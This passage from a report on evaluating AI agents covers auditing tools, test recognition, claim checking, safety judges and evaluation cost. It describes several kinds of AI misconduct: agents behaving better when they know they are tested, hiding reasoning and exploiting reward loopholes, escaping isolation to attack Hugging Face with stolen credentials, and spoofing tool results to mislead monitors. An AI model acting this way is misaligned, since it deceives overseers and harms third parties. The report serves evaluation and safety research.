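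The quality scores were also a poor guide to which agents completed the most requests, with a rank correlation of only 0.23 across the nine agents. GPT-5.4 mini had the highest quality score but met only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share. It made few tool calls, which gave it a high efficiency score whether or not the customer got an answer. With only nine agents, the true correlation could be much higher or lower, but GPT-5.4 mini's result is enough to make the quality score an unsafe substitute for the completion rate.

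Every agent scored lower on the follow-ups than on the first request, by between 2 and 16 points on the last one. Some of this decline may come from how the follow-ups are judged rather than from agents losing track of long conversations. When the judge scores a follow-up, it isn't given the tool results from earlier requests, so if an agent correctly reuses a date it found earlier, the judge may treat the date as invented. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much of the decline this explains. Giving the judge the whole conversation would be a simple way to find out.

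### Auditors that look for bad behaviour

A simulated customer usually plays someone who wants the agent to succeed, whereas an auditor tests whether it can lead the agent into deception, sabotage or other harmful behaviour. Anthropic's open-source Petri, released in October 2025, uses one model as the auditor and another as the judge.

A researcher first writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. For the airline, the instruction might be to test whether the agent hides a failed booking change from a customer who is about to leave for the airport. The auditor then writes the agent's system prompt, invents a booking tool and sends the first message as the customer. When the agent calls the tool, the auditor makes up the result, perhaps "OK" at first and then an error. If the agent reports the error honestly, the auditor can return to an earlier point instead of starting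 again, and try a different approach, such as having a manager tell the agent to keep complaints down. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it on dimensions such as deception and flattery.

Anthropic's first trial used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. In one group of scenarios, the agent found evidence of wrongdoing at the organisation it worked for. Models sometimes tried to report it even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. They may have been responding more to how much the story resembled wrongdoing than to any actual harm. Ordinary transcripts would be unlikely to contain such a case.

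Petri is suited to exploring many behaviours, whereas Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often one behaviour occurs. Bloom analyses the researcher's description of the behaviour, generates scenarios that might elicit it, runs the conversations and has a judge score each one. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10, meaning the behaviour is clearly present. The first published results covered four behaviours in 16 models, including sabotage when instructed and self-preservation.

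Anthropic validated Bloom by comparing judge models' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best judge, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Anthropic also tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from versions deliberately given a quirk through their system prompts. It did so for nine of ten quirks.

A high rank correlation means that the judge puts the transcripts in nearly the same order as people do, but the judge may still use a different cut-off. A judge that added two points to every score would keep the same ranking but could greatly increase the share above 7. Bloom's percentages are therefore safer for comparing models under one judge than for estimating how often a behaviour occurs.

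Auditors can also work from a prepared list of tricks, such as claiming false authority or inventing policies. In *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026), an expert first sets the goals and scoring rules, and a model then uses these tricks to pressure the agent. Several judges score the finished transcript and vote again if they disagree too much. Bousetouane reports that even a small local model could expose weaknesses in agents built on much larger models, though subtle cases still needed a comparison with a stronger evaluator. He works for the company that develops the system, so independent tests would be valuable.

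### Comparing agents that met different conversations

The main benefit of interaction is that it produces behaviour no stored transcript contains. A transcript can't show whether a new agent would ask for a missing date or give in when a customer insists for the third time. But interaction also makes agents harder to compare, because each one has a different conversation. Suppose one booking agent asks for identification immediately and another chats first. The simulator may then volunteer the customer's preferences to only one of them. A difference in their scores would reflect both the agents' abilities and what the simulator happened to tell them.

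Repeating each task reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove a simulator's consistent tendencies. Using several simulators helps with these, although most of the simulators Zhou and colleagues tested were too cooperative in similar ways. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents first, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. Replacing the simulator or auditor partway through a comparison adds another source of error.

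Adaptive auditors make agents even harder to compare, because they may take a different approach with each one. To separate differences between agents from differences between conversations, researchers can freeze a conversation just before the critical decision and have every agent continue from there. This is less realistic, because an agent may have to continue from messages it would never have written.

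If an auditor finds no deception in 100 independent conversations, the true rate in conversations of that kind could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The rate might be higher with a more skilful auditor, or with real customers who do things the auditor never thought of.

### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would with real customers. In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests by showing them 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored the answers with AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher probability of being a test than a randomly chosen real case. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. Both were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots. The models in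 the study are now more than a year old, so current ones may well do better.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from automated audits. That is a lower bound on how often the model suspected a test, since it could do so without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model behaved somewhat worse in some scenarios. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on knowing that it was being watched, although interfering with a model's internals can also have other effects.

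Another remedy is to make the test more convincing. The second version of Petri, from January 2026, has a model review the auditor's messages and invented tool results for realism, and sends unconvincing ones back for revision. This should catch obvious giveaways, such as a placeholder used as a customer's name or a company with no files except a confession of fraud. Success is hard to measure because an agent that stops mentioning that it might be in a test may find the scenario convincing, or may still suspect a test without writing it down. Comparing its behaviour in audits with its behaviour in similar real conversations would help to distinguish these explanations, if the developer has enough such conversations.

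## Judging faithfulness

Faithfulness covers both what an agent states and the reasons it gives for its actions. The two need different tests, because a judge can check a statement against a web page or a database row but can't look up the cause of an action.

### Checking a report claim by claim

The usual way to check statements comes from FActScore (Min et al., 2023). A language model splits a text into short factual claims. For each claim, the evaluator retrieves relevant passages from a trusted source, and a judge labels the claim as supported or not. The score is the share of claims that are supported. For an agent's report, the source can be the tool results in the trajectory, the web pages the agent cited, or both.

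Suppose an airline's agent tells a customer ten things about her new flight. Nine of them, including the flight number, departure time and terminal, match what the tools returned. The agent also says that the booking is confirmed, but the last status from the booking tool was "awaiting payment". The message scores 90% because nine of its ten claims are supported. A message that got only the terminal wrong would score the same, although that mistake is much less likely to make her miss the flight. The agent could also raise its score to 95% by adding ten true details about the aircraft and the meals.

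One remedy is to mark some claims as critical. Gou and colleagues (2025), in *Mind2Web 2*, do this with a tree of yes-or-no checks. Each branch of the tree gets a score:

```
score = 0                                  if any critical check fails
score = average of the non-critical checks if every critical check passes
```

A branch with only critical checks scores 1 if they all pass. If "the booking is confirmed" is marked as critical, the first report scores 0 and the report with the wrong terminal scores 8/9, or 89%. As with grading notes, someone has to decide in advance which claims are critical.

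If an evaluator checks only cited claims, an agent could improve its score by citing pages only for its safest claims. Suppose a research agent makes ten claims and cites a page for six of them, and the pages support five. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) would report both the share of cited claims with support, 83%, and the share of all claims with support, 50%. *DREAM* (2026) instead takes the harmonic mean of the share of claims with a citation, 60%, and the share of cited claims with support, 83%. This gives 70%, so missing citations lower the score even when the citations given are good.

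### One call for the report or one for each claim

A judge can also read the whole report in one call and give it a score. This is simpler, but the judge has to find each error in a long text by itself. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, compared the two approaches on reports from research agents. They planted one error, such as a missing piece of evidence, in a copy of each report, and counted a judge as right if it scored the original higher than the copy. The table shows the percentage of pairs each judge got right when using a rubric.

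| Judge | Whole report | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5 | 56.9 |

All four judges did better with passages, but the comparison favours passages because the judge received the one that contained the planted error. In practice nobody knows where the error is, so the judge would have to read every passage and could raise a false alarm on any of them.

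A judge that gave both versions the same score counted as wrong, and one small error may not change a coarse score, so the low figures don't mean that the judges did worse than guessing. Ties may also explain why the rubric helped so much. Without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro got only 23.2% of the pairs right even when it read single passages. With it, the score was an average over several criteria, which is less likely to tie. Reading the whole report worked better for a few kinds of error, such as an answer that drifts away from the question, because a single passage may not reveal them.

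Checking single claims works only if the judge gets the right evidence, which is hard to find in a very long source. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives*, studied this problem in summaries of stories. An ordinary judge gave full marks to a summary of *The Lord of the Rings* that said Sauron was pursuing Gandalf, when he was pursuing Frodo.

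NarrativeFactScore evaluates the faithfulness of story summaries. It goes through the story scene by scene and lists how the characters relate to one another. It repeats this several times, keeps the relationships that come up often, and merges different names for the same character. It then splits the summary into claims and gives the judge the most relevant scene and the three most relevant relationships for each claim. On book-length stories, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, compared with 0.16 for FActScore.

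The correlation with human judgments fell from 0.47 to 0.25 without the list of relationships, and to 0.19 when the evaluator built the list in a single pass. A careless list was no better than none, and may have been worse. Even a correlation of 0.47 leaves a lot of disagreement with people. An evaluator could build a similar list for a long agent run, recording the state of each booking after every step, but it would need the same care.

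Incomplete official records can mislead a judge too. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges decided whether a cited document was still in force with the help of a list of replacements. When the list was correct, they did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed entries from it, the judges missed many replaced documents that they had caught from the texts alone. Warning them that the list was incomplete restored most of the lost performance for three of the four judges, but it also brought back their false alarms.

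### Opening the cited pages

A judge that can't open a cited page has to guess whether the page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that fetches each cited page and asks a judge, in one call per claim, whether the page supports the claim. For each of the 11 frontier models they tested, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Most of the unsupported claims would be hard to spot from the model's report alone.

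More searching reduced the share of cited claims that had support. GPT-5.4's share fell from 79% when it could make only two tool calls to 17% with 150 calls, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The evaluator may have wrongly marked some claims as unsupported, because it treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it and counts uncertain cases as unsupported.

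Mind2Web 2's judge also opens the cited pages, but it follows a script written for each task. One model call extracts names, prices and links from the agent's answer, and others check those details against the pages. If a task asks for a paper and its first author's email address, and the agent found the wrong paper, the script doesn't check the email address. A task has 34 checks on average. A language model drafted the scripts and people corrected them. The benchmark as a whole took at least 1,000 hours of human work.

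To test the judge, Gou and colleagues had a person repeat 720 of these checks. The person and the judge disagreed on 35. A developer of the judge scripts reviewed these cases with the person and attributed 27 to human error, one to sources that contradicted each other, and seven to errors by the judge. In four of those seven, the relevant text was in a collapsed section of the page.

That is an error rate of about 1%. The true rate may be higher, because a developer helped settle the disputes and nobody re-examined the 685 checks on which the judge and the person agreed, though both could have been wrong. Even at the measured rate, the chance of getting all 34 checks right would be about 72% if errors were independent.

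Shi and colleagues also found that giving judges tools raised F1 by an average of about 13 points across all their tasks, which include some search tasks from Mind2Web 2.

A team can save some of this work by running a simpler check first. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a program looked up each citation, and a judge with web search then re-examined only the 31,980 the program had labelled fabricated or unverifiable. The second stage was essential because the program alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. Nobody re-examined the citations the program had accepted, so any fakes among them went undetected.

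A page can support a claim and still be wrong or out of date, so the judge in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) searches the wider literature. It reads the report for context, finds relevant documents and queries each one in detail, repeating the process until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. On the paper's own benchmark, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an earlier fact-checker, and 14.3 points more accurate than a general research agent used for the same job.

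Human labels are a weak reference for such claims. Specialists with PhD-level training correctly labelled only 60.8% of test claims hidden in reports from their own fields. Four fifths of those claims contained planted errors, so calling every claim unsupported would have scored 80%. The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed evidence that verification agents had found. Huang and colleagues now let agents challenge the benchmark's labels, and an auditor decides each dispute. This probably makes the labels more accurate, but it may also favour judges that resemble the agents that proposed the changes.

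### How strict the judge is

The measured share of unsupported claims depends heavily on the judge. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the same cited answers to five judges. The most lenient found about 3% of the citations unsupported and the strictest up to 18%. The table shows how the judges did on 208 scientific claims with human labels.

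| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% |

Goo and colleagues compared three of the judges on 300 cited sentences and found that when one judge flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. Differences in strictness alone could explain much of this disagreement. For example, if one judge flags 3 citations in 100 and another flags the same 3 plus 15 more, the first accepts 83% of what the second flags. Consistent with this, the three judges were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90.

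A team can set its own cut-off if it has claims that people have labelled as unsupported. Suppose it has 99 of them and wants to catch 90% of such claims in future. The judge scores how well the source supports each claim, and the team flags every new claim that scores at or below the 90th-lowest of those 99 scores. This works only if the new claims resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set a cut-off to catch 90% of unsupported claims, using claims paired with unrelated passages from the same paper. It caught only 37% of a harder set, in which the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim.

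People also differ in how strictly they judge faithfulness. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 94.1% of claims and with another on 82.4%, mostly because the model flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted. The annotators labelled different claims, which may explain part of the gap.

Agreement can be much higher when the evidence is short and fixed. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse time series, the human annotator worked from the question, a reference answer and the agent's answer, and chose from the same five labels as the judge. The annotator and the judge agreed on 98.4% of the faithfulness labels (kappa 0.917).

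### Whether the stated reason caused the action

Suppose the airline's agent refuses to change a booking and accurately explains that the fare rules forbid it. The customer's profile also contains a note that she often complains, which the agent never mentions. The agent could have given the same explanation whether it refused because of the fare or because of the note.

A judge that reads one transcript can't distinguish between these agents. It can find contradictions, for example if the agent earlier described the same fare as flexible. A contradiction shows that part of the account is wrong, but consistency doesn't show that the stated reason was the real one. A judge's explanation of its own verdict can also be consistent without giving the real reason.

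To find what caused an agent's decision, researchers have to change something and run the agent again. For example, if they suspect that a note led the agent to refuse a task, they can restore the run to just before the refusal and remove only the note. Agents vary from run to run, so both versions need repeating, perhaps 20 times each. If the agent refuses 16 times with the note and four times without it, the note accounts for about 12 of the 16 refusals. If the agent's reasoning mentions the note in only three of the 16, it left out the real cause in at least about nine.

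The same test works on the reason the agent gave. If the agent refuses just as often after the researchers make the fare flexible, the fare restriction was not necessary for the refusal.

For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. Some hints were harmless, such as a professor's opinion, while others were improper, such as an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. They corrected for switches that would have happened by chance, using the rate at which models switched to non-hinted answers.

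Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit a planted loophole that rewarded wrong answers. They used it on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the test environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

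A 2026 follow-up by William Walden, *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, found that models could deny using such hints even when asked directly about unusual content in the prompt. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so the rates may differ for agents that act over many steps.

Reasoning that omits a hint can still be useful for oversight. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down, but a complicated plan is harder to carry out that way. METR tested this in 2025 with hints that a model had to work through before it could use them, and the reasoning almost always showed that work. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reported that monitors with access to a model's reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions and answers.

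A suspicious passage in an agent's reasoning is a good reason to investigate a run. But some bad decisions are as simple as following a hint, such as refusing a customer because of a note in her profile. These don't require a plan and may not show up in the reasoning, so the lack of a suspicious passage doesn't show that the run was fine.

A single-turn judge with one call per claim is a reasonable choice for checking an agent's statements when the evidence fits in the prompt. A tool-using judge is better when the evidence is on pages it has to open. Neither can establish why the agent acted, because that requires researchers to change a fact and run the agent again. Scoring those runs can still be simple, with a program that compares the actions and a single-turn judge that checks whether the agent's reasoning mentions the changed fact.

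## Judging safety

An agent can complete its task, describe its work accurately and still cause harm. For example, the airline's agent might move a booking to Thursday as requested, but first email the customer's passport details to an address it found in an old message. The final booking is correct, so the agent passes a check of task completion. A safety judge has to detect the email, which may be the only harmful step in a run of perhaps fifty.

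A series of actions can be unsafe even when each one is acceptable. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai et al., 2025) gives the example of a financial assistant that makes several valid transfers, which together lock the customer's money into risky investments that are hard to sell. A judge that looked at each transfer separately would pass them all.

Permission also depends on the situation. Switching off the electrical devices in an empty house is usually fine, unless they include the security cameras. The judge has to identify what the devices do and infer what the owner would have wanted.

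Unsafe runs are also rare in ordinary use, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real cases. But missing an unsafe run is usually worse than checking a safe one. If a miss is as bad as 100 unnecessary checks, any run with more than about a 1% chance of being unsafe is worth checking. A judge tuned for overall accuracy would pass most of those runs.

### Strict and lenient labels

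Luo and colleagues built ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 agent runs, to test safety judges. They ran three models on tasks from four existing safety benchmarks. Experts labelled each run as safe or unsafe and marked the borderline cases. The main risk is an outside attack in 817 runs and harm the agent causes by itself in the other 1,476. The experts then relabelled the borderline cases among those 1,476 runs under a strict standard and again under a lenient one.

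About 57% of these runs are unsafe under the strict standard and 39% under the lenient one (calculated from the published error rates). The choice of standard therefore changes the label of nearly one run in five.

The choice between a strict and a lenient standard also changes which judge looks better. With a plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 83.5% of runs under the strict standard and GPT-4.1 on 78.2%. Under the lenient standard, Claude fell to 74.1% and GPT-4.1 rose to 90.0%. Both sets contain the same runs, so almost all of the difference comes from the labels. An airline that hasn't decided how to treat borderline cases can't tell which of these judges suits it.

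### Early tests on recorded runs

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for safety judges of this kind, contains 569 much shorter records, averaging 2.6 turns and 206 words. Most came from earlier work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The others, such as the one in which the agent switched off the security cameras, involved no attacker. Annotators labelled 52.7% of the records unsafe and described the risk in each.

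Each judge analysed a record and then labelled it. GPT-4o had the highest F1, 74.5%, and the other ten models scored 61% or lower. Yuan and colleagues compare these scores with random guessing, which would score 51%, but a judge that answered "unsafe" every time would score 69%. GPT-4o flagged 85% of the unsafe records and 48% of the safe ones.

The judge's errors depended on whether there was an attacker. On the prompt-injection records, it missed 8.5% of the unsafe cases and flagged 58% of the safe ones. On the other records, it missed 28% of the unsafe cases and flagged 11% of the safe ones. In one case it got wrong, an agent had posted a link on Twitter that let people edit a file when it should have let them only comment. Nothing in the record looks like an attack, so the judge had to infer what strangers could do with the link.

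Adding two worked examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's false alarm rate from 48% to 33%, but also lowered its recall from 85% to 77%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that a few fixed examples can't cover the range of possible risks.

*OS-Harm* (Kuntz and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar judge to agents that operate desktop software. Its 150 tasks cover harmful requests from users, prompt injection, and harmful mistakes by the agent. The judge labelled each run for completion and safety, with F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.79 against human labels. The safety score is not directly comparable with GPT-4o's on R-Judge, because F1 depends on the proportion of runs that are unsafe.

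In more recent work, the judge gives a verdict before the agent acts. *StepGuard* (2026) describes TS-Bench, a benchmark in which the judge receives the available tools, the history so far and the agent's proposed tool call, then decides whether the call would be risky. This ties the verdict to a particular step and leaves time to prevent the harm, but the judge can't see what the call would do. *StepGuard* also excludes controversial cases from one of the two subsets it uses, so the results on that subset provide little information about borderline permissions.

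### Reasoning from earlier cases

AgentAuditor, the evaluator that Luo and colleagues tested on ASSEBench, picks different examples for each run it judges. It starts with a collection of past runs and summarises each one by its scenario, type of risk and the agent's behaviour. It groups similar runs and keeps one typical run from each group, which gave 24 runs for R-Judge. The judge model then receives each of these runs with its correct label and writes reasoning that leads to that label.

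To judge a new run, AgentAuditor finds the eight stored runs with the most similar text. It keeps the three with the most similar scenario, risk and behaviour, and adds them to the prompt along with their reasoning. The same model then judges the new run.

AgentAuditor is a multi-turn evaluator because its search for examples depends on the summary of the new run. You et al. count retrieving stored evaluation material as one of the steps a judge can take. However, AgentAuditor gathers no new evidence about the run, so it can't detect that a payment went through if the record omits this.

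Luo and colleagues also gave the same models the same records with a plain single-turn prompt. The table shows the results on the 1,476 safety runs under the original labels. The false alarm rates are calculated from the published recall, precision and accuracy.

| Judge model | Unsafe runs caught, plain prompt | Unsafe runs caught, AgentAuditor | Safe runs flagged, plain prompt | Safe runs flagged, AgentAuditor |
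|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48% | 91% | 8% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 41% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 79% | 16% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 85% | 99% | 34% | 25% |

AgentAuditor raised overall accuracy for all ten models tested, but higher accuracy can hide an increase in missed unsafe runs. With the plain prompt, Claude caught every unsafe run but flagged 41% of the safe ones. With AgentAuditor, it flagged half as many safe runs but missed about one unsafe run in 18. An airline that considers misses much worse than false alarms might still prefer the plain prompt.

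The comparison also gives AgentAuditor an advantage, because its prompt includes labelled runs from the same dataset as examples and the plain prompt has none. Luo and colleagues excluded those runs from the test, but the examples still show the judge how the annotators separated safe runs from unsafe ones. Gemini's accuracy on the safety runs was 67.8% with the plain prompt, 86.1% when AgentAuditor used examples from R-Judge, and 90.9% when it used examples from the same dataset. Most of the gain didn't depend on examples from the same dataset.

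Both the choice of examples and their written reasoning affected accuracy. On R-Judge, Gemini's accuracy was 81.2% with the plain prompt, 82.8% with three random examples and their reasoning, and 83.3% with three similar examples but no reasoning. With similar examples and their reasoning, it was 96.1%.

That last figure may be too high for new data because it depends heavily on the settings. Two other ways of grouping the runs also produced 24 examples, but accuracy was only about 87%. Changing the length of the numerical vectors used to compare texts from 512 to 384 lowered the original figure to 91.7%, and a length of 768 lowered it to 93.6%. Luo and colleagues chose 512 after comparing results on R-Judge itself. Accuracy also fell to 83.3% when six of the 24 stored runs had wrong labels.

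AgentAuditor claims to reach human-level accuracy. It compares Gemini's accuracy on several full datasets with the average accuracy of experts, who labeled 50 runs from each dataset without discussing them.

| Dataset | Experts' average accuracy | Gemini with AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| ASSEBench, attacks | 94.3% | 93.2% |
| ASSEBench, safety | 94.0% | 90.9% |

The claim is reasonable for R-Judge and for attacks, since a gap of a point or so means little with 50 runs. It is weaker for the safety runs, where the harm tends to be subtler. The team that built the evaluator also produced these results. *DRAFT* (2026) lists similar gains on ASSEBench as a whole, but it takes some of its figures from the original paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

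Another option is to train a small single-turn judge. ShieldAgent has seven billion parameters and was trained on 4,000 labelled runs. It judged 85.1% of the ASSEBench safety runs correctly, better than any of the ten general models with a plain prompt. Its training runs came from one of the benchmarks that also supplied tasks for ASSEBench, which may partly explain this result. Its developers reported 91.5% accuracy on their own test set, whereas Luo and colleagues measured 85.7% on runs from the same benchmark but couldn't examine the developers' test set to explain the difference.

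### When one run in a thousand is unsafe

About half the runs in these benchmarks are unsafe. Suppose instead that an airline has a million runs to check and one in 1,000 is unsafe. A single-turn judge with 95% recall and a 2% false alarm rate reads every run. A tool-using judge with 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate then checks the flagged runs, for example by querying booking and payment records.

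| | Unsafe runs | Safe runs | Share that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the single-turn judge | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Still flagged by the tool-using judge | 902 | 999 | 47% |

The single-turn judge flags 2.1% of all runs, but only 4.5% of those flagged are unsafe. The tool-using judge removes about 19,000 false alarms, which raises precision to 47%. It also clears about 48 unsafe runs, and the 50 that the single-turn judge missed are never passed to it. Overall recall is therefore 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

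If that recall is too low, the airline can have the single-turn judge flag more runs. With 99% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, it would send about 10% of runs to the tool-using judge. Overall recall would rise to 94%, and precision after both stages would fall to 16%.

All these figures assume that the two judges' errors are independent among safe runs and among unsafe runs. The judges probably make some of the same mistakes. A harmless run that looks suspicious may fool both, so the tool-using judge would repeat more than 5% of the single-turn judge's false alarms. If it repeated 20% of them, precision would be 18% instead of 47%. Shared errors would raise recall, however. The unsafe runs that the single-turn judge catches would tend to be the obvious ones, so the tool-using judge would catch more than 95% of them, and overall recall would be between 90% and 95%. Giving the tool-using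 judge evidence that the single-turn judge didn't have should make shared false alarms less common.

The assumed error rates are also optimistic. Gemini with AgentAuditor had a precision of 92% on the ASSEBench safety runs but flagged 10% of the safe runs. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.9%. Tools don't guarantee a reliable second check either, since the tool-using judges in AJ-Bench still passed many of the failed database runs.

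Recall is also hard to measure when unsafe runs are rare. After the single-turn judge has checked the million runs, only about one in 19,600 of those it didn't flag is unsafe. A person who read 1,000 of these at random would probably find no unsafe runs, and so learn little about how many the judge had missed. The airline could instead test the judge on known unsafe runs, including ones that an auditor such as Petri or Bloom has provoked, but these may be easier or harder to spot than the unsafe runs in its own records.

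### Reading the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how the investigators used language models to read the evidence.

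OpenAI found 1,196 of the transcripts by searching for the name of the message board, and an earlier selection brought the total to about 1,300. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the board held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to look for patterns and pick out short passages for people to read. These agents often directed other agents. The analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits and produced well over a thousand pages of reports.

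To check whether the search had missed many agents, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check tested how complete the transcripts were, but not whether the GPT-5.6 Sol agents interpreted them correctly. The investigators spot-checked the interpretations where they could, but the transcripts and reports were hard to follow, and METR says the investigators often had to rely on the models' conclusions.

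Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The models also had trouble distinguishing attempts to trick the automated scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so the investigators combined the two categories.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. A rubric that specified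 whose approval counts might have prevented this mistake.

METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the analysis agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, so it was partly judging its own copies. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed one. The model's cybersecurity safeguards also interfered with reading the transcripts until OpenAI gave the investigators access without those safeguards.

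METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors, but nobody could have read everything by hand in the time available. The method was useful for finding important passages and reconstructing events, but much less reliable for deciding what an agent had intended.

The transcripts could be misleading too. Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false tool results of this kind. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the joint report, describes a command that should have printed "REAL" and then waited, but the transcript shows it finishing immediately and printing "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small, easily noticed tests like this one, but METR points out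 that more ambitious tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. A judge that reads only the transcript couldn't detect such tampering, so an evaluator also needs logs that the agent can't change.

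## What each kind of evaluator costs

Model providers charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher price for the text it writes (output). One call therefore costs:

```
cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price
```

LLM judges take in many more tokens than they output, so the length of the record usually determines most of the cost. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), three Qwen models returned 211,386 responses, each in a single call. Calls averaged about 7,600 input tokens and 59 output tokens. The total cost was an estimated $288, or about 0.14 cents per response, excluding failed requests and retries.

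A judge's token use also depends on how much of the run it reads. In *MCAIR* (2026), a judge based on GPT-4o mini used 1,160 tokens per run when it read only the agent's final answer and 4,960 when it read the whole trajectory.

### A loop that resends its history

A tool-using judge makes several calls, and the model keeps no memory between them. The evaluator usually has to send the rubric, the trajectory and all earlier tool results again each time. If the first call has *T* input tokens, each later call adds *d* more, and there are *n* calls, the total is:

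```
input tokens = T + (T + d) + ... + (T + (n − 1)d)
             = nT + d·n(n − 1)/2
```

Suppose the airline's rubric and booking transcript come to 20,000 tokens, and each database check adds 2,000. A judge that makes 15 calls rereads the rubric, the transcript and all earlier results on each call, so it reads 15 × 20,000 + 2,000 × 105, or 510,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for a single-turn judge. With 30 calls the total would be 1.47 million, nearly three times as much as with 15, because the number of tokens reread from earlier checks grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

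Long tool results add the most tokens when they arrive early. If the judge opens a 10,000-token web page on its second call, the page appears in the next 13 calls and adds 130,000 tokens. In AJ-Bench, Shi and colleagues reduce this by having the model summarise each web page before the judge reads it. A 500-token summary would cut the 130,000 tokens to 16,500, including the 10,000 read to produce it, but it may leave out information the judge needs.

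The same formula applies to debates. Three judges who read the 20,000-token transcript and vote once use 60,000 input tokens. If they debate for five rounds and each round adds 1,500 tokens of arguments, they use 345,000.

Loops also take longer, since each call can start only after the previous one finishes. The judge calls in *MCAIR* took one to three seconds on average. At that speed, 15 calls in a row would take 15 to 45 seconds, plus the time the tools take to run.

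### What prompt caching changes

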